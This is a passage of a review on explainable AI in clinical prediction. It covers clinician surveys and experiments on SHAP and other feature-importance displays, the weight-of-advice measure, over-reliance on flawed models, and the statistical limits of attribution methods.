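*Bridging the Trust Gap* (Yesmin, Shirmin and Bristy, 2026) reports a survey of 14 health professionals in Bangladesh about a model of risk in pregnancy. For each of three cases, participants chose among a risk score with minimal context, a SHAP explanation, and a hybrid display that combined SHAP with the patient's measurements and readable rules based on broad categories such as "elevated" blood pressure. Participants chose the hybrid in 30 of the 42 comparisons, SHAP alone in ten and the risk score in two. The margin was narrowest in the high-risk case, where eight participants chose the hybrid and six chose SHAP alone.

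Clarity ratings averaged only about 3 out of 5 in each case, so participants who preferred one display did not necessarily find it especially clear. They may also have preferred the hybrid as much for the patient's measurements as for the rules, since the survey did not test the two separately. All 14 participants had less than five years' experience, and more senior clinicians might have chosen differently.

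The top-ranked feature in the Bangladeshi model was a score for access to health care in the patient's region, which Yesmin and colleagues had generated from regional statistics and added to an existing dataset. Participants complained that the model lacked obstetric history and the stage of pregnancy, but Yesmin and colleagues report no complaint about the access score. Access to care is a plausible risk factor, and an importance chart would not have shown clinicians that the scores were synthetic.

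Two other surveys asked clinicians little more than whether they agreed. *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* surveyed 12 cardiologists, who read reports on heartbeats that a language model had helped to produce from SHAP values. Eleven agreed that the reports increase trust in the model's prediction. *Aligning deep learning and interpretable models for blood cell classification* asked nine laboratory staff whether the SHAP-based explanation for each of 18 images matched their own reasoning, and they agreed at least somewhat 96.9% of the time. The first survey measured trust and the second measured plausibility. In either one, a participant could have misread the SHAP values and still answered favourably.

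High ratings for plausible explanations fit what clinicians say they want. For *What Clinicians Want*, Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) interviewed ten doctors from intensive care and emergency medicine in Toronto about imaginary prediction tools. The doctors wanted to know which features drove a prediction so that they could compare it with their own judgement, especially when the two disagreed. Doctors are likely to rate a chart highly if it confirms their judgement, even if they couldn't explain what its numbers measure.

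Small samples are good for finding problems but poor for estimating how common they are. If a third of all clinicians would have trouble with an axis label, there is an 87% chance that at least one person in a group of five will. Seven of the 15 German participants were unclear about SHAP values. Even if the 15 had been a random sample, rather than recruited through professional networks and referrals, that result would be consistent with anything from about a quarter to 70% of similar clinicians being unclear.

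### What people can answer

In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) tested how well people understood explanations of QCancer, a British tool that estimates a patient's risk of having cancer. They analysed answers from 94 members of the public and 69 medical students, who read descriptions of invented patients with the tool's estimates and explanations of them.

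The experiments compared SHAP with a simpler method called Occlusion-1, which changes one feature to the value of a healthy 40-year-old, keeps everything else the same and records how much the predicted risk changes. One invented patient, a 65-year-old heavy smoker with indigestion and difficulty swallowing, had a predicted 31.9% risk of cancer of the gullet or stomach. The prediction would have been 30.8 percentage points lower without the difficulty swallowing and 28.7 points lower if the patient were 40.

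Each of these figures is easy to put into words, but they cannot be added up. The six figures in this explanation sum to about 108 percentage points, more than three times the patient's risk, because the tool's estimate is high only when several risk factors occur together, so removing any one of them lowers it greatly. Totals by clinical domain would therefore be meaningless. SHAP values can be summed because they divide up the difference between the patient's estimated risk and the baseline risk.

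All participants saw SHAP as a bar chart. Half also saw occlusion scores as a bar chart, and the other half saw them as a list of sentences. To measure comprehension, Rago and colleagues asked participants to identify the most important feature, rate how well they understood the explanation from 0 to 10, and choose which of four descriptions correctly explained the percentages shown. Guessing would give the right description 25% of the time.

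| | Public | Medical students |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the top feature in at least three of four cases | 72% | 86% |
| Self-rated understanding, SHAP chart | 5.62 | 6.18 |
| Self-rated understanding, occlusion chart | 5.49 | 6.81 |
| Self-rated understanding, occlusion text | 6.55 | 6.73 |
| Chose the right meaning, SHAP | about 32% | about 24% |
| Chose the right meaning, occlusion | about 24% | about 39% |

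(The last two rows convert the published odds into percentages.)

Most participants could find the top feature, but few could say what its percentage meant. Only the medical students' score for occlusion was reliably better than guessing. The students did no better than chance on SHAP, although they rated their understanding at about 6 out of 10 and every chart came with a short text on how to read it. Their true rate of choosing the correct description for SHAP could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 47%, which is below half even at the upper end.

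The question may have been part of the problem, as Rago and colleagues recognise. The right answer for SHAP was an abstract phrase about a feature's representative importance across different configurations of the other features. One of the wrong answers was "the portion of the predicted risk associated with the feature". This is clearly wrong for occlusion, as the sum of 108 shows, but nearly right for SHAP in this experiment. The comparison was with a healthy 40-year-old, whose risk of this cancer is close to zero, so the SHAP values divide up almost all of the patient's predicted risk. A student who chose that answer may have understood the chart fairly well. It would be a real mistake for the usual SHAP chart, which compares a patient with the average patient, because the average risk can be substantial.

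In the experiments, people's sense of understanding also depended on the format. When Rago and colleagues pooled the results for charts and sentences, both the public and the medical students said they understood occlusion better than SHAP and trusted it more. But when they analysed the formats separately, only the sentences got higher ratings for understanding than the SHAP chart in both groups. The public rated the sentences about a point higher than a chart of the same numbers, so the sentence format accounted for much of occlusion's apparent advantage in that group. The medical students rated the occlusion chart and the sentences about equally.

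The public trusted the sentences more than the SHAP chart, and the students trusted the occlusion chart more than the SHAP chart. Rago and colleagues did not test a text version of SHAP because they could not find wording that was both simple and accurate, so the experiments cannot show whether SHAP would also seem clearer in words. If such wording is hard to find for one SHAP value, it will be no easier to find for a sum of several.

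The students' results may not apply to experienced clinicians. In the intubation survey, practising clinicians got at least three-quarters of the answers right with every display. That looks much better than the students' result, but comprehension scores depend heavily on the questions, and the students would also have scored well if asked only which bar was longest.

### How rarely researchers check

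Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, examined 82 studies in which people evaluated explanations from a working AI system. The most common type of explanation was feature importance, which appeared in 58 studies. Thirty-three studies measured understanding, most often by asking participants whether they understood. Only two tested understanding with a questionnaire, and neither had mainly medically trained participants. One was about a chatbot that explains the causes of cancer to patients' relatives, and the other about risk factors for heart disease.

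Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues find the reliance on self-reports surprising, because people are known to overestimate how well they understand things. Small samples are also common, with 16 participants or fewer in 21 of the 41 studies that used only quantitative methods. The review's search ended in May 2024.

Many developers do not ask clinicians whether they find the explanations intuitive. *A review of evaluation approaches for explainable AI with applications in cardiology* (Salih, Boscolo Galazzo and colleagues, 2024) covered 213 cardiac studies. According to *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, almost half of them did not evaluate their explanations. Most of the rest compared their explanations with earlier medical literature, and only 11% relied on feedback from healthcare professionals. Comparison with the literature is easy, but it tests whether an explanation is plausible rather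 than whether it is faithful to the model.

Asking experts does not necessarily solve this. Salih and colleagues list several criteria for expert evaluation, and two of them, plausibility and clinical relevance, amount to agreement with what doctors already think. Their list also includes a more demanding criterion, simulatability, which is whether a person can predict how the model will behave on new data.

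A test of this kind would suit domain totals. A researcher could show physicians the Taichung weaning chart, with ventilation at 0.310, and ask whether poor ventilator readings reduced a particular patient's predicted chance of weaning. The researcher could also ask whether 0.310 means 31% of the prediction, or which domain would rank first if the chart included all 300 features. The first and last questions can't be answered from this global chart, so "cannot tell" would have to be among the options. The test could run as an online survey, as the QCancer experiments did.

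## What the displays do to clinical decisions

Several groups have tested how explanations affect clinicians' decisions, mostly with charts of individual features and sometimes with explanations of medical images. None of the experiments described here added up feature importance by clinical domain, so they are only indirect evidence about cumulative displays.

### Weight of advice

A common measure of influence is weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from a first estimate towards the advice given. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, give the formula:

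weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) ÷ (first estimate − advice)

Suppose a surgeon plans to order four units of blood for an operation, and the software recommends two. The weight of advice depends on the final order:

| Final order | Weight of advice | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 5 units | −0.5 | The surgeon moved away from the advice |
| 4 units | 0 | The surgeon ignored it |
| 3 units | 0.5 | The surgeon went halfway |
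| 2 units | 1 | The surgeon adopted it |
| 1 unit | 1.5 | The surgeon overshot it |

Now suppose the surgeon orders three units. If the patient needs two, the advice has brought the order closer to the right number, but if the patient needs four, it has left the order one unit short. The weight of advice is 0.5 in both cases because it measures how much the surgeon accepted the advice, not whether the advice was correct. A display that raises the weight of advice will help patients when the advice is better than the doctor's own judgement and harm them when it is worse.

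The measure is also unstable when the first estimate is close to the advice. Changing an order by one unit gives a weight of 1 if the gap was one unit, but 0.25 if the gap was four. With no gap, the formula divides by zero. Nicolson and colleagues, who studied estimates of the length of a pregnancy, excluded cases in which the first estimate was less than a week from the model's.

### An experiment on blood transfusion

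*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) describes an experiment with 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before surgery. They read short patient cases, made a decision, saw the software's advice and decided again. The advice came in three versions:

- the result only
- the result with a SHAP explanation
- the result with the SHAP explanation and a clinical interpretation.

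Every clinician saw all three versions, and the researchers varied the order so that practice would not favour any of them. The average weight of advice was about 0.5 for the result only, 0.6 with SHAP and 0.7 with the clinical interpretation as well. The table gives the averages by seniority and by department. (The group sizes are inferred from the published averages.)

| Group | Clinicians | Result only | With SHAP | With SHAP and interpretation |
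|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty | 11 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Fellows | 9 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Residents | 43 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Medical departments | 24 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Surgical departments | 20 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Emergency departments | 14 | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Other departments | 5 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.82 |

The faculty, the most senior of these doctors, moved only a third of the way towards a result shown without explanation, but nearly three-quarters of the way when it came with both a SHAP explanation and a clinical interpretation. More than half of that increase came with the SHAP explanation. Among the residents, the clinical interpretation made the bigger difference. With only 11 faculty members, this difference between the groups could easily be due to chance.

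In the surgical departments, the three versions did not differ significantly. The surgeons' average rose from 0.48 to 0.58, and 20 people are too few to rule out a real effect of that size. Still, the experiment gives little support for expecting the same benefit in every department, which is a problem for a tool meant to guide decisions before surgery.

The third version added a clinical interpretation, as text, to the SHAP chart. The experiment therefore shows that SHAP with the interpretation persuades doctors more than SHAP alone, but it does not show that the interpretation persuades them more with SHAP than without it. A version with the result and the text but no chart might have done just as well, since Rago and colleagues found in the QCancer experiments that the format of an explanation often mattered more than its content. A hospital deciding whether to build a chart at all would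 need a test of that fourth version.

Usability ratings rose along with acceptance. The three versions averaged 60.3, 68.5 and 72.7 on the System Usability Scale, a ten-item questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. The extra material did not make the software seem more complicated. The clinicians' average agreement that it was unnecessarily complex was 1.97, 1.97 and 1.94 out of 5. Their confidence in using it rose from 2.75 to 3.30 and then 3.49.

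Clinicians who trusted the software more, or were more satisfied with it, also tended to accept more of its advice. The experiment compared acceptance, trust, satisfaction and usability, none of which shows whether clinicians ordered a more suitable amount of blood. The results are good evidence that explanations can change clinicians' decisions, but whether those changes are improvements depends on how good the advice was.

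### Earlier experiments on sepsis

Two experiments from 2023 had already tested feature importance in intensive care, with less encouraging results. Both used versions of the AI Clinician, a system that recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis. It does not estimate a risk, so it is not quite a clinical prediction model.

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe both treatments for 16 patients each. For each patient, the doctor saw either no advice, what other doctors had prescribed, the AI system's recommended doses, or those doses with a simple feature-importance explanation. The researchers then compared the prescriptions made with advice to those made without it for the same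 patients.

The system's recommendation alone shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml per hour, compared with 85 ml per hour when it came with an explanation. For vasopressors, the two shifts were the same. The advice clearly influenced the doctors, but adding an explanation made no measurable difference. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* also found that advice strongly influenced doctors, who changed their prescriptions in 105 of the simulation's 228 trials after seeing the system's suggestions.

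Nagendran and colleagues offer several reasons why the explanation may have added nothing. The recommendation alone may have changed the doctors' decisions as much as they were willing to change them. The explanation was basic, and some doctors said the variables it listed did not seem physiologically plausible. The doctors also had to make many demanding decisions in a row, so they may have decided early whether to use the explanations at all.

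The doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations at only about 2 out of 5, and those who rated them higher did not follow the explained advice more closely. This casts doubt on studies that rely on ratings alone. In the transfusion experiment, by contrast, acceptance was associated with trust and satisfaction. The results may differ because the transfusion researchers used questionnaires with several items about each version, while Nagendran and colleagues asked for a single rating at the end.

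The second experiment, *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), found a clear effect on ratings. Twenty-four intensive-care clinicians each treated four patients from a research database. They received no advice for the first patient and a written recommendation for the second. For the third, they also saw a SHAP chart of the five most influential variables, and for the fourth, a chart of alternative treatments. On a seven-point scale, they rated the advice 0.83 points more useful with the SHAP chart than with words alone, and they said it increased their confidence more.

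The AI Clinician sorts each patient into one of 750 groups, called states, and recommends a treatment for that state. The SHAP chart in this experiment showed which variables had put the patient in the state, but not why the system recommended more or less fluid for it. Clinicians still found the advice more useful with the chart. They may have valued the chart as a summary of the patient, or taken it for a justification of the treatment. The versions always came in the same order, so the clinicians may also have come to like the system more as they got used to it.

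Results from other experiments are mixed on whether feature importance is persuasive. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, explanations did not significantly change satisfaction, trust or understanding. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* compared several ways of supporting a diagnosis. Agreement with the software averaged 0.63 when it showed feature contributions and 0.76 when it showed examples, compared with 0.42 for the Centor score, a simple clinical rule. Feature contributions may therefore be one of the less persuasive kinds of explanation, which is a drawback only if the software's advice is good.

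### When the model is wrong

A randomised trial published in *JAMA* in 2023 used deliberately biased models to test whether explanations protect clinicians from bad advice. The participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. According to The Hospitalist, 226 saw predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. Each participant read nine cases of acute respiratory failure and judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

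According to Patient Safety Learning's summary, *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), clinicians were 4.4 percentage points more accurate with a standard model and its explanations than on their own. Biased predictions lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points, and explanations did not significantly reduce that loss.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes explanations that showed a biased model was using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians mostly failed to use this evidence.

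This trial is the strongest evidence here against relying on explanations as a safeguard, because it was large and randomised and measured correct diagnoses. However, its explanations marked regions of an image, and clinicians can easily overlook a highlighted patch of bone on an X-ray. A bar labelled "bone density" at the top of a chart might have made more of them suspicious. The trial did not test such a chart, and a domain total would probably hide the clue again by including bone density under a broader heading such as "imaging".

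Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, used patient records instead of images. Their study is part of ALFABETO, a project on whether patients with COVID-19 who come to a hospital in Pavia, Italy, need admission or can be treated at home. The models use clinical data, two blood tests, past illnesses and features from chest X-rays. Five emergency doctors and five infectious-disease specialists each reviewed ten past patients and saw three explanations for each:

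- a SHAP chart for a boosted-tree model
- an AraucanaXAI tree, which is a small decision tree that imitates the same model for patients like this one
- a Bayesian network, a separate model that people can read directly as a diagram of linked probabilities.

After a training video, the doctors rated how understandable each explanation was and how much it helped them decide. SHAP scored highest on both, and the doctors chose it as the most suitable explanation in 58% of the reviews. Bergomi and colleagues attribute this to its simple visual form. Infectious disease specialists chose SHAP 72% of the time. Emergency doctors chose it only 44% of the time and AraucanaXAI 36%, perhaps because AraucanaXAI's trees resemble the flowcharts they already have in mind, as one of them remarked.

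On average, the doctors agreed with 86% of the predictions, although half of the predictions were wrong. The researchers picked five correct and five incorrect predictions for each doctor, so the 50% is not the model's accuracy. Orłowska (2024), in *A mixed-methods investigation of clinician attitudes towards explainable AI*, a thesis on the same study, writes that only half the cases "showed correct classification", which sounds like a finding about the model.

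The doctors accepted at least 72% of the model's errors, although they had been told that some predictions were wrong. Each of the ten doctors judged ten cases, and together they agreed with the model 86 times out of 100. Only 50 of the predictions were correct, so at least 36 of those agreements were with the 50 wrong ones.

Bergomi and colleagues describe this as a sign of possible over-reliance, which seems fair, but the study cannot show that SHAP, or explanations in general, caused it. The doctors gave their opinion of the prediction once per patient, after seeing all three explanations. They never saw a prediction without an explanation and did not record their own decision first. The correct predictions also came first, so each doctor saw five of them before the first wrong one. The researchers chose this order to avoid putting doctors off the explanations, but it may have made them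 too trusting.

"Wrong" here means only that a prediction differed from what the hospital had done with that patient during the pandemic. Some of those patients were probably borderline, and a doctor could reasonably have sided with the model. Recordings of two doctors thinking aloud suggest that the wrongly predicted cases were harder. One doctor spent longer looking at these patients' data but hardly ever disagreed with the prediction. Each doctor accepted 90% of the predictions they saw, including at least four of the five wrong ones. They spent an average of 17 seconds on each SHAP chart and more than 30 on each AraucanaXAI tree. Bergomi and colleagues suggest that the extra effort of reading the trees might encourage doctors to think more critically. This is worth testing because, if it is true, the most intuitive display may not be the safest.

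There is also some evidence that explanations help. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, identified 11 in which clinicians' trust matched the quality of the software. Relevant explanations, signals of certainty and feedback on performance seemed to help. In one study that included both correct and incorrect recommendations, clinicians given explanations were better overall at accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice. But the review also lists that study among three in which reliance on the software was accompanied by over-reliance or a related bias. It links these problems to time pressure and to explanations that seemed highly reassuring.

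### Different effects on different readers

An average can hide large differences between clinicians. Nicolson and colleagues asked nine sonographers and an obstetric trainee to estimate how far a pregnancy had advanced from an ultrasound image of the foetal head. Sonographers normally work this out from measurements, so judging it by eye was unfamiliar. The participants assessed 65 images in three stages, at least a day apart: first without help, then with a model's estimate, and finally with the estimate and an explanation. The explanation matched parts of the image to similar parts of images the model had learned from.

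| | Alone | With estimate | With estimate and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Agreement with the model | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Weight of advice | – | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |

The model's estimate made the participants much more accurate. Adding the explanation raised their confidence slightly but had no significant effect on their accuracy, reliance on the model or trust in it. Agreement with the statement "I trust the algorithm" fell from 3.3 to 3.0 out of 5, a change that could be due to chance. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, by contrast, 79% of the acute-care clinicians surveyed agreed that understanding how AI generates its outputs increases trust. An explanation that clinicians find confusing may not have the effect they expect of explanations in general.

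With the explanations, six participants became more accurate, two of them by about a week. The other four became less accurate, two of them by more than four days. No characteristic the researchers recorded beforehand, such as age or experience, predicted who would benefit. Participants who afterwards called the explanations helpful had generally improved, so self-reports matched changes in accuracy better than in the sepsis experiment. There were exceptions, including the participant whose accuracy fell most, who had found it "interesting seeing visually how the AI concluded" the age.

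Nicolson and colleagues also checked whether each participant was right to rely on the model. They counted over-reliance when a participant moved towards the model's estimate although their own first estimate was closer to the truth, and under-reliance when a participant did not move towards the model's estimate although it was closer. The labels do not depend on whether the final estimate improved. Suppose the true age is 200 days, a participant first estimates 190, the model estimates 212 and the participant settles on 198. This counts as over-reliance, although the participant's error fell from 10 days to 2.

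When participants had explanations, under-reliance was the more common mistake. The model's average error was only 9.4 days, so most people would have done better to follow it more closely. In the *JAMA* trial, clinicians would have done better to follow the biased models less, so the same rise in weight of advice would be harmful there.

The study always showed the explanations last, so practice may account for some of the changes, including the small rise in confidence. Ten people are also too few to rule out a modest benefit. But the overall pattern is not unusual in imaging. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Seeing a model's prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, a statistically significant increase. Adding an explanation raised it to 88.5%, but that further increase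 was not statistically significant.

### A working system tested on past patients

AICare, the Chinese system that lists features by category and plots them over a patient's risk curve, is the closest to a domain display in these experiments, although it doesn't add up the scores within each category. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* tested it with 16 kidney and obstetric staff, including physicians, nurses and medical students. Each assessed five patients with AICare and five with an ordinary summary of the records that gave no prediction. The kidney staff estimated the risk of death within a year for patients on long-term dialysis, and the obstetric staff estimated the risk of premature birth.

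With AICare, perceived workload fell from 47.5 to 41.6 out of 100, and confidence rose from 3.29 to 3.71 out of 5. Both changes were statistically significant. Average time per patient barely changed, at just under two minutes.

Eight of the kidney staff classified 25 of 40 patients correctly without AICare and 29 of 40 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. The five senior clinicians improved from 14 of 25 correct to 20, while the three junior ones fell from 11 of 15 to 9. The sample is far too small to show that the system helps experts and harms beginners. But the results also don't show that the extra confidence was justified, and confidence rose more among the juniors than the seniors.

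Screen recordings of 12 participants give a possible reason for concern about juniors. The senior clinicians inspected individual points on the risk curve more than three times as often as the juniors, and compared the patient's history with the current readings more often. The researchers interpret this as a sign that experts test the model's logic while beginners rely on it, but they recorded only three juniors, so this is a hypothesis. In the Pavia study, by contrast, the more experienced doctors agreed with the model more often, and Nagendran and colleagues found no clear link between experience and following the advice.

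In the interviews, a chief physician caught an error in AICare's written summary, which was produced by a language model and flagged a digestive disease that the patient's data did not show. Another doctor said that the system's emphasis on sodium and parathyroid hormone "opened up my thinking" and would have prompted her to look at the literature. A third lost trust when AICare gave cystatin C, a blood marker of kidney function, more importance than conventional knowledge would suggest. The chief physician had compared the summary with the patient's record, whereas the other two were judging plausibility, and the interviews do not establish whether either of them was right.

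AICare also supplied the prediction, the risk curve and the written summary, any of which could have reduced the workload, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the feature list. Although the participating hospitals already use the system, the experiment used past patients whose outcomes were known, so nobody's care depended on the answers. The transfusion, sepsis and Pavia experiments also used vignettes or past cases. Such experiments can show how doctors respond to a display, but not whether patients fare better.

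### Asking questions instead of reading charts

*Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) compared a dashboard with an assistant that answers typed questions. Both used the same SHAP values, counterfactuals and "what if" calculations to explain the same small decision tree for heart disease. The assistant's language model selects which calculation to run but never receives the result, so it can't misreport the numbers.

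Barbu and colleagues recruited ten people with backgrounds in health care or public health, but excluded five whose answers showed signs of AI assistance or other improper participation. The remaining five found the assistant easier to use and clearer than the other tool, typically by two points out of five, but trusted the two about equally. The participant with the most clinical experience rated both tools the same, and all three interviewees wanted a combination of the two.

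The most useful result for designers of importance charts came from asking participants which feature contributed most to a particular patient's prediction. Using the assistant, four of the five correctly named the patient's resting blood pressure. Using the dashboard, they were asked about a different patient, and all five named thalassaemia status, the top feature for the model as a whole. The dashboard showed the global and local charts side by side, and two participants said they could not tell which one the question referred to.

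The assistant caused a different confusion. One participant, when asked to describe the model behind the predictions, named the language model that ran the conversation. Someone who confuses the two models may judge the reliability of a heart-disease prediction by how fluently the assistant writes.

Five people are too few to show how common either mistake is, but clinicians could easily confuse global and local importance when reading cumulative displays. A physician who sees the Taichung weaning model's domain totals beside one patient's chart could apply the ventilation total of 0.310 to that patient, even if that patient's prediction depends mainly on laboratory results. Printing "all patients" above one chart and "this patient" above the other would take almost no effort, and a question like the one Barbu and colleagues asked would show whether the labels work.

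## Where attribution misreports what the model relies on

The numbers on a chart may be a poor guide to what the model relies on, even when a clear label tells clinicians which patients the chart describes. This happens mostly because features are correlated, which is common in hospital data. In *Shapley variable importance cloud for interpretable machine learning*, Ning, Ong and colleagues (2022) found that 11 of 21 variables recorded in intensive care had moderate to strong correlations.

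### Similar measurements share the credit

Suppose peak airway pressure is a model's most important feature, with a score of 6, and albumin is second with 4. The developer adds mean airway pressure, which rises and falls with the peak, and retrains the model. If the new model relies on the two pressures equally, each scores about 3 and albumin becomes the top feature, even though the predictions have barely changed.

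Adding up scores by domain repairs this. Both pressures belong to ventilation, so the domain gets its 6 points back. This is one of the best arguments for cumulative displays, but it fails when similar measurements belong to different domains. Creatinine and urine output both reflect kidney function, for example, but one counts under laboratory results and the other under fluids. Suppose kidney function is worth 6 points to a model and ventilation 5:

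| Kidney measurements in the model | Laboratory | Fluids | Ventilation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine only | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Creatinine and urine output | 3 | 3 | 5 |

With both measurements, ventilation ranks first, even though the model relies on kidney function as much as before. A separate kidney domain would solve the problem, but physicians might not think to look there for a blood test. A simpler solution is to add a note under the chart that lists closely related features from different domains.

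Even within a domain, adding up SHAP values does not always restore the original score exactly. Kumar and colleagues show this algebraically with a duplicated feature, and the small fever and cough model can illustrate it with numbers. In Model A, each symptom has a SHAP value of 30 for a patient with both. Suppose the data contain a duplicate cough column, and the software accounts for the fact that either column reveals the other. In two-thirds of the possible orders, a cough column comes before fever and cough adds 20 points. In the other third, fever comes first and cough adds 40. Cough therefore averages about 27 points, or 13 for each column, and fever rises to 33. A grouped Shapley value for the two cough columns would restore cough's original 30.

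Boosted trees often divide credit unequally between two correlated features. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, explain that the feature used for the first split absorbs most of the signal the two share, leaving less for the other to add in later trees. In their idealised version of boosting, the leading feature outscores the other by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between them. A correlation of 0.9 gives a factor of about five, although their experiments led them to correct the formula, which reduced the gap. Which feature leads can depend on random choices made during training. This hardly changes the domain total if both features are airway pressures, but if they are creatinine and urine output, retraining the model could move most of the credit for kidney function from laboratory results to fluids.

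### Scores based on patients who could not exist

Permutation importance depends on shuffling one feature's values among patients. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) warns that this can produce "impossible data", such as children who are retired. This could happen in many ways with the mortality model of Karim and colleagues. Its features include both age and age squared, so shuffling age alone could create an 80-year-old whose age squared is 900. Shuffling the minimum respiratory rate could put a patient's lowest rate above their highest. The training data contained no such patients, so the model's predictions for them reveal little about how it makes predictions for real ones.

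These impossible patients can make correlated features look too important. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) illustrates this with a graph of two closely related features. The real data lie in a narrow band along the diagonal, while the shuffled data fill the whole square. In the corners, where there are no real data, a random forest bases its prediction on training cases that may differ from the shuffled case in both features, so the prediction can change a great deal and even an irrelevant feature can appear important. Sharing credit lowers the scores of correlated features while this effect raises them, so a reader cannot tell from the chart whether a score is too low or too high.

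One remedy is to shuffle values only among similar patients, such as by exchanging systolic pressures between patients with similar diastolic pressures. But *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020), a review, points out that this changes what the score means. It measures what a feature adds when the others are already known, so two near-duplicates can both score close to zero even if the model uses both heavily. Shuffling a whole domain together keeps each patient's minimum below the maximum, but it can still combine one patient's ventilator settings with another's blood oxygen.

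### What replaces an unknown feature

SHAP has a similar problem. It needs predictions for patients with some features unknown, but most models require a value for every feature, so the software has to fill in the missing values. There are two main ways to do this.

Suppose a model predicts a 30% risk of death for patients with high creatinine and 10% for the rest, and ignores urine output completely. Half the patients have high creatinine, and the same half have low urine output. For one of these patients, the prediction is 10 percentage points above the average of 20%. The two methods divide those 10 points differently:

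| Source of the missing values | Creatinine (laboratory) | Urine output (fluids) |
|---|---|---|
| Any patient, at random | +10 | 0 |
| Patients who match on the known features | +5 | +5 |

Random values break the link between urine output and creatinine, so the software can't infer anything about the prediction from urine output alone. With matched patients, low urine output indicates high creatinine, so either measurement is enough to predict 30% and the software splits the credit between them.

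Kumar and colleagues call the choice a catch-22. Random values create unrealistic patients, while matching requires modeling how all the features are related and can give credit to a feature the model never uses. Some researchers consider that credit a paradox, but others welcome it because it can expose a proxy, a feature that stands in for another one the model should not be using. For a physician who wants to know what this model uses, the first row of the table is the right answer. The fast SHAP method for trees is a partial compromise. It estimates the missing information from the training patients who reached each branch, but gives no credit to a feature that none of the trees use.

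A feature's contribution also depends on who the patient is compared with. Suppose a model adds half a percentage point of risk for every year of age. For a 70-year-old, age contributes +2 points in a unit where the average age is 66, but +15 points in a comparison with a healthy 40-year-old, the baseline in the QCancer experiments. If low albumin contributes +4 points in the first comparison and +6 in the second, albumin ranks above age in the first chart and below it in the second. Both charts are correct, so each needs a label identifying the comparison used.

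General-purpose SHAP software often compares a case with a small sample of records, commonly 100. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) redrew this sample while keeping the model and the case the same. A neural network's usual top-ranked feature stayed first in about 96–97% of runs on a diabetes dataset of 392 people, but in only 70% on a much larger credit dataset. Explanations of confident predictions could also vary a good deal. The fast SHAP method for tree models avoids this particular problem because it does not need a random sample.

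### Objections to Shapley values, and some replies

Kumar and colleagues conclude that Shapley's rule is generally unsuited to measuring feature importance. Besides the problems with duplicates and missing values, they object to how it handles models that multiply features together. If three independent features each average zero and a patient's values are 1, 2 and 10, the prediction is 20 and each feature gets a third of it, despite their different values. This objection seems weaker than the others, because setting any one of the three to its average would reduce the prediction to zero, and in that sense they matter equally.

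They also point out that people usually want an explanation of why one thing happened instead of another. SHAP explains why a prediction differs from the average prediction, but there may be no patient with that average risk. A physician might prefer to know why a patient's risk is higher today than it was yesterday.

Hwang and colleagues reply that filling in missing features is a decision about what to ask, rather than a flaw in Shapley's rule, which gives a unique answer once the developer has specified how to fill the gaps. This deals with the mathematical objection, but clinicians benefit only if the display states the choice in words they understand. Au and colleagues offer a partial reply to the problem of duplicates, noting that scoring features in suitable groups can make the assumptions behind these methods more realistic. That would help with two airway pressures, but not with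 creatinine and urine output in their usual domains.

Attribution scores have a more serious limit when used to judge how the model would respond to a change in a feature. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines methods that, like SHAP, produce scores that add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline. It proves that for sufficiently flexible models, including typical neural networks, these scores can be no better than random guessing for telling whether a small change in a feature would affect the prediction at all, or whether a small increase would raise or lower it.

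Suppose a model predicts risk from lactate alone. It gives one patient a 30% risk, and its average prediction is 10%. The SHAP value of lactate for this patient is +20 percentage points, the difference between this prediction and the average. It doesn't show whether a slightly higher lactate would raise the predicted risk, lower it or leave it unchanged, because that depends on the slope of the model's curve near this patient.

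The theorem is a worst-case result over all the models that a flexible method could produce, so it does not show that SHAP usually misleads people about clinical models. It does not apply to linear models, for which SHAP values indicate the direction. The proof also assumes that the model can form sloping lines. Boosted trees cannot, because they predict in flat steps, but the lactate example works for them too. Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in experiments on eight standard datasets, so the problem is not purely theoretical.

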